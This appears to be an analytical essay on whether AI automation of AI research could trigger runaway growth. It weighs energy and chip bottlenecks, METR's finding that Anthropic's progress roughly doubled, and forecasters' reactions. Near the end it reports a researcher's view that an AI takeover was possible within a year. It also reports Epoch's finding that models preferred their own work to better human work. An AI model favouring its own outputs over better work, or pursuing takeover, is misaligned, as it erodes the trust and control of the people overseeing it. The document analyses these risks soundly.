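Even 5 percent automation can matter in a sector with a high return to research. If r is 4 for chips and 1 percent more AI labour adds 0.05 percent to chip research, the chip loop adds 0.2 to the total. That would lift a software loop with a strength of 0.9 to 1.1, past the threshold of 1, but it would lift the 0.58 calculated earlier from OpenAI's figures only to 0.78. AI's contribution to chip research would have to be about twice as large to raise that total above 1.

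In the model, bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. This is a good answer to a shortage of human labour, but it doesn't address delays that would remain after full automation. Robots would also need time to build a chip factory.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has studied how long data centres wait for equipment. The newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* gives the waiting times for three kinds of equipment, and the table compares them with a three-month training run.

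| Step | Time it takes | Times it fits into six years |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 3 months | 24 |
| Getting high-end memory chips | 1 to 2 years | 3 to 6 |
| Getting electrical transformers | 2 to 3 years | 2 to 3 |
| Getting gas turbines | 5 years | 1 |

An explosion within six years would therefore have to rely mostly on software and on better chips from existing factories, unless the waiting times fell a great deal. Better chips can replace old ones in the same data centre, so they don't always need a new power supply.

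### What the energy figures show

In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, roughly double their present use, if governments kept to their stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). The Chinese news report *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (东方财富网, 2026) adds that in some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more electricity than those markets now use at their peak. Fewer than a hundred large AI projects would need 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain uses at its peak.

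Money has not removed these limits so far. Kauf (2026) reported in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a June presentation for the IEA, that five technology companies were investing more, largely in data centres, than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. Yet shortages of energy equipment and computer components had kept the IEA's central projection for data centres in 2030 close to the one it made in 2025. This is evidence against a fast financing loop, but it rests on a projection that does not assume anything like a fully automated construction industry.

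Computing power can still grow much faster than the electricity supply if chips become more efficient. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that AI-focused data centres will triple their power use by 2030. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has been doubling every year. Five more years of that would multiply it by 32, so each unit of electricity would have to support about 11 times as much computation. Even keeping the current pace therefore depends on the chip technology loop, or on human engineers doing the same work.

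BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that some developers are planning their own gas-fired power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. By its figures, developers had proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power but were building only 5.6. These developers may have to wait for turbines instead, since turbine makers' order books are full for the next three years, according to Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026).

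### Limits that yield over years

None of these shortages has to be permanent. Turbine buyers wait partly because there is a queue, which would shorten if manufacturers built more factories, but the newsletter says manufacturers are cautious about adding much capacity. Makers of electrical transformers are expanding more quickly. Rystad Energy expects the capacity they add each year to rise from 86 gigavolt-amperes in 2025 towards 160 by 2028, about 23 percent a year. That is fast for heavy industry but much slower than the recent growth in computing power.

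Some remedies don't require new factories. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants, batteries and data centres, are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. Agreements for data centres to use less power when the grid is busy could release some capacity sooner. AI could help plan these agreements, but grid operators and regulators would still have to accept them.

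An input that grows slowly limits research differently from one that is fixed. In one of the earlier examples with a fixed stock of chips, even unlimited research labour made research only 5.7 times as fast. If the stock doubles every year, that ceiling doubles too, reaching 46 times the original speed after three years. But once labour is plentiful, research can speed up only as quickly as the supply of chips grows.

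If better AI doesn't change how quickly that supply grows, technology settles into steady growth. For growth to run away, AI also has to make the supply grow faster and faster, for example by shortening the time it takes to build factories and power plants. Waiting times are therefore a useful sign of whether the wider loop is closing, and for now they suggest it isn't. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that bottlenecks in energy equipment and chip manufacturing have tightened, and forecasts that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, will last until at least the end of 2027.

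Growth could still run away even if its pace is limited by construction. 80,000 Hours describes Epoch AI's GATE, a model of the whole economy in which companies reinvest earnings from AI in more computer hardware. The simulation begins when AI can do 10 percent of economically important tasks. With the default assumptions, the economy doubles within five years and is then growing by 20 percent a year. After 15 years, it is 30 times its starting size and growing by 50 percent a year.

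The speed of such an explosion would depend on how quickly robots could build a complete set of solar panels, chip factories and more robots. Nobody knows the minimum time this would take. 80,000 Hours points out that fruit flies can reproduce, including growing a brain, in about a week, but no one has built an industrial system that copies itself nearly that fast.

Getting permission to build could take longer than construction. The IEA reports that local opposition to data centres is growing and that planning systems are under strain. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill suggest that an explosion using all three loops may be more likely to involve China and the Gulf states, which have strong industries and more permissive regulation, whereas a software explosion would most likely start in the United States.

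## What partly automated laboratories show so far

By autumn 2026, AI was doing much of the work at the leading AI companies, although people still directed the research. Outsiders could therefore start to measure what happens as AI takes over more of the research loop. In the most thorough attempt, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

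### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, but it saw their scores and the dates when most employees could start using them. Those dates matter because a model can speed up a company's research long before the public hears of it.

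The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR compared how fast the scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 (earlier rate = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of benchmark tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
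| METR's judgement from all the evidence | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR found that most of the other assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to the uncertainty. At the bottom of that range, there is hardly any acceleration to explain. METR offered two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. The main analysis may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

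Anthropic's progress had also been relatively slow just before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. But adding newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change more plausible.

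METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. AI was mainly helping people do research, though staff described early signs that it was working more independently on some parts of model training.

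### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

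*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strongly diminishing returns. This counts against skeptics who expect a shortage of chips or data to cancel out any gain in research labour almost at once. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is among the evidence we would most need to judge whether growth could run away, so outsiders can't tell how close any of them were.

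A year may also be too short to reveal a limit on research speed. In the earlier example of a technology whose research could go at most ten times as fast, growth took 26 months to fall back to its original rate. An evaluator who visited the laboratory in the first year would have seen very fast progress and might not have noticed the limit.

### A threshold set at twice the old pace

Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company had already met it.

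In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

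METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, concluding that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR said the staff survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The report also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which METR later estimated had happened.

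No current method can distinguish a factor of 1.97 from one of 2.03. The number 2 also has no special role in the equations for runaway growth, which depend on how strongly each improvement contributes to the next.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. She reasons in three steps:

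- Progress comes from both better algorithms and larger training runs. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. She widens this to between 2 and 3, because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
- Better algorithms take both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute doesn't grow any faster, research labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4- to 9-fold.
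- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, it takes still more labour to keep up the new pace, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

A tenfold gain here means that each researcher can do ten days' work in one. A team of ten would get less done, because it would lose time to coordination.

The result depends on the relative weights assumed for labour and compute. Under the Greenblatt formula that Kwa used, which gives labour slightly more weight, the second step requires a gain of about 3.5- to 7.4-fold.

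Anthropic's staff similarly reported, in informal emoji polls on Slack, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average in October. Cotra thinks this fits her estimate surprisingly well, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls measure individual people's work, as does the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic reported, and earlier studies found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

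### Evidence from outside Anthropic

OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months, which means the share doubled about every four weeks. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. OpenAI's statement fits a rise from 0.01 to 1 percent of research compute as well as a rise from 0.5 to 50 percent. The share also measures how much compute AI coding used, not how much the coding achieved.

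In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

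AI models' preference for their own work would be a particular problem in a closed loop, where AI would have to judge which results to build on. But Epoch AI studies trends in the AI industry, and its tasks may call for more open-ended judgement than training a model does. The 17-point gap between two models with similar ECI scores also suggests that AECI, which METR relied on, could miss large differences in research ability.

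Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's capability update of 20 November). Once the best models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, it can no longer show which of them is better. Harder tasks can take skilled people days or weeks, so timing people on them is expensive. If this continues, it could be harder in 2027 than in 2026 to tell whether progress is speeding up.

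### Why a doubled pace can come from a weak loop

A loop can double the pace of progress without coming near the threshold for runaway growth. Suppose that AI companies triple their staff and computing power every year, and that this alone makes algorithms three times as efficient each year. Now add a loop in which better AI also contributes research effort. Each improvement brings a further improvement s times as large, where s is the loop strength, and that one brings another. If s is below 1, these add up, and growth settles at

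1 / (1 − s)

times its old rate. A loop with a strength of 0.5 therefore doubles the pace and keeps it there. If the companies stopped adding people and chips, growth would fade.

METR's figure of about 2 is for overall capability. If algorithms were improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, as Cotra calculates, and that pace were steady, the loop strength would be 0.6 to 0.67. That is far above Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 and slightly above the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from generous assumptions, but below 1.

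The staff polls suggest a similar strength. Staff reported a fourfold gain around April and a 12-fold gain in October, a threefold rise in six months. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 14 points a year on AECI, so at twice that pace they gained about 14 in those six months. A threefold rise over 14 points is about 8 percent per point, roughly half the 15 percent at which the loop could sustain itself. This is only a rough check, because the two polls asked different people in different ways.

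But nobody knows whether the new pace is steady. The table shows what would happen under each of five possible causes. It uses the Jones equation with λ and β both equal to 1, and assumes that outside research effort triples each year unless otherwise noted. Each row starts with the change in research effort needed to make the first year twice as fast as normal.

| Cause | October 2025 to October 2026 | Next 12 months | Following 12 months |
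|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gain from AI, with no loop | 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Outside effort grows ninefold in the first year, then threefold again | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Loop strength 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Loop strength 0.8 | 2 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Loop strength 1.1 | 2 | 12 | Infinite |

The effects of a one-time gain and of automated research look the same in the first year and then diverge. After a one-time gain, the pace falls because the same researchers face harder problems. Progress has sped up before for a reason other than automated research. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities had accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because companies had introduced reasoning models. If a similar new technique explains most of the recent speed-up, progress in 2027 should drift back towards the old rate unless another one follows.

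If money is causing the acceleration, the pace of progress should follow spending. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this rise in the growth rate comes from adding the companies together. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Higher revenue pays for more research compute, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out such an increase. Allowing for this extra research compute, Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. On that view, progress in 2027 would slow if Anthropic could not keep buying chips so quickly.

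Loops with strengths of 0.8 and 1.1 both speed up progress in 2027, though only the stronger one would produce runaway growth without outside help. The table also exaggerates the difference between them, because the equation leaves out the months between models. A pace of three or four times the old rate in late 2027 would make a one-time gain an unlikely explanation, but it would not prove that growth was running away.

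To isolate AI's effect on the pace of research, someone would have to subtract the effect of extra staff and chips. Anthropic could compare periods when its research compute grew quickly with periods when it grew slowly. If the pace kept rising during the slow periods, AI would be the more likely cause. Increasing gains in research productivity from each ECI point would be another sign, especially if they passed 15 percent per point.

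### How forecasters reacted

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's assessment. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had moved the forecast dates only slightly earlier. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI that a company would rather keep than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

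The forecasters used METR's doubling and its 80 percent guess to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Even their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November.

They then used several methods to predict when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Predicted date |
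|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Their own model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

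These methods agree partly because most of them use the same data from Anthropic. If METR's estimate or the staff polls are too high, several of the dates would all shift. The earliest date also comes from the model that had just failed to predict the speed-up. When Lifland and colleagues required that model to match a smaller speed-up in May as well, its predicted date moved later. They looked into why it had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

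They also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if software alone can produce a singularity. Because the model assumes a runaway, it can help estimate how fast one would go, but it isn't evidence that one will happen.

Cotra likewise wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) went less far in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and warning that some people were overreacting. Mowshowitz also reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

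### The skeptics' reading

The size of the surprise is a reason for caution. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. When a result looks very unlikely in advance and the measurements are consistent with a speed-up of anywhere from 1.1- to 2.9-fold, the true figure is probably closer to what people expected than the central estimate is. However, METR had evidence that it could not publish, and Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters should have raised their estimates months earlier, since Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in September.

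In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O’Shei (2026) accepts that AI tools are bringing practical gains but objects to extrapolating from them to superintelligence. Like other skeptics, O’Shei expects faster engineers to end up waiting for computer time, power and clean data, shifting the pressure to the hardware and to the people and systems that check results.

METR's estimate already includes some of that waiting. AECI measures finished models, so a doubled pace is the gain left after researchers waited for chips and discarded failed ideas. If staff really were about 12 times as fast, these delays and harder problems absorbed most of their extra speed. Waiting for chips has not stopped progress from accelerating so far, but Anthropic was buying more chips throughout the period, and its published data don't show how long the waits would have become without them.
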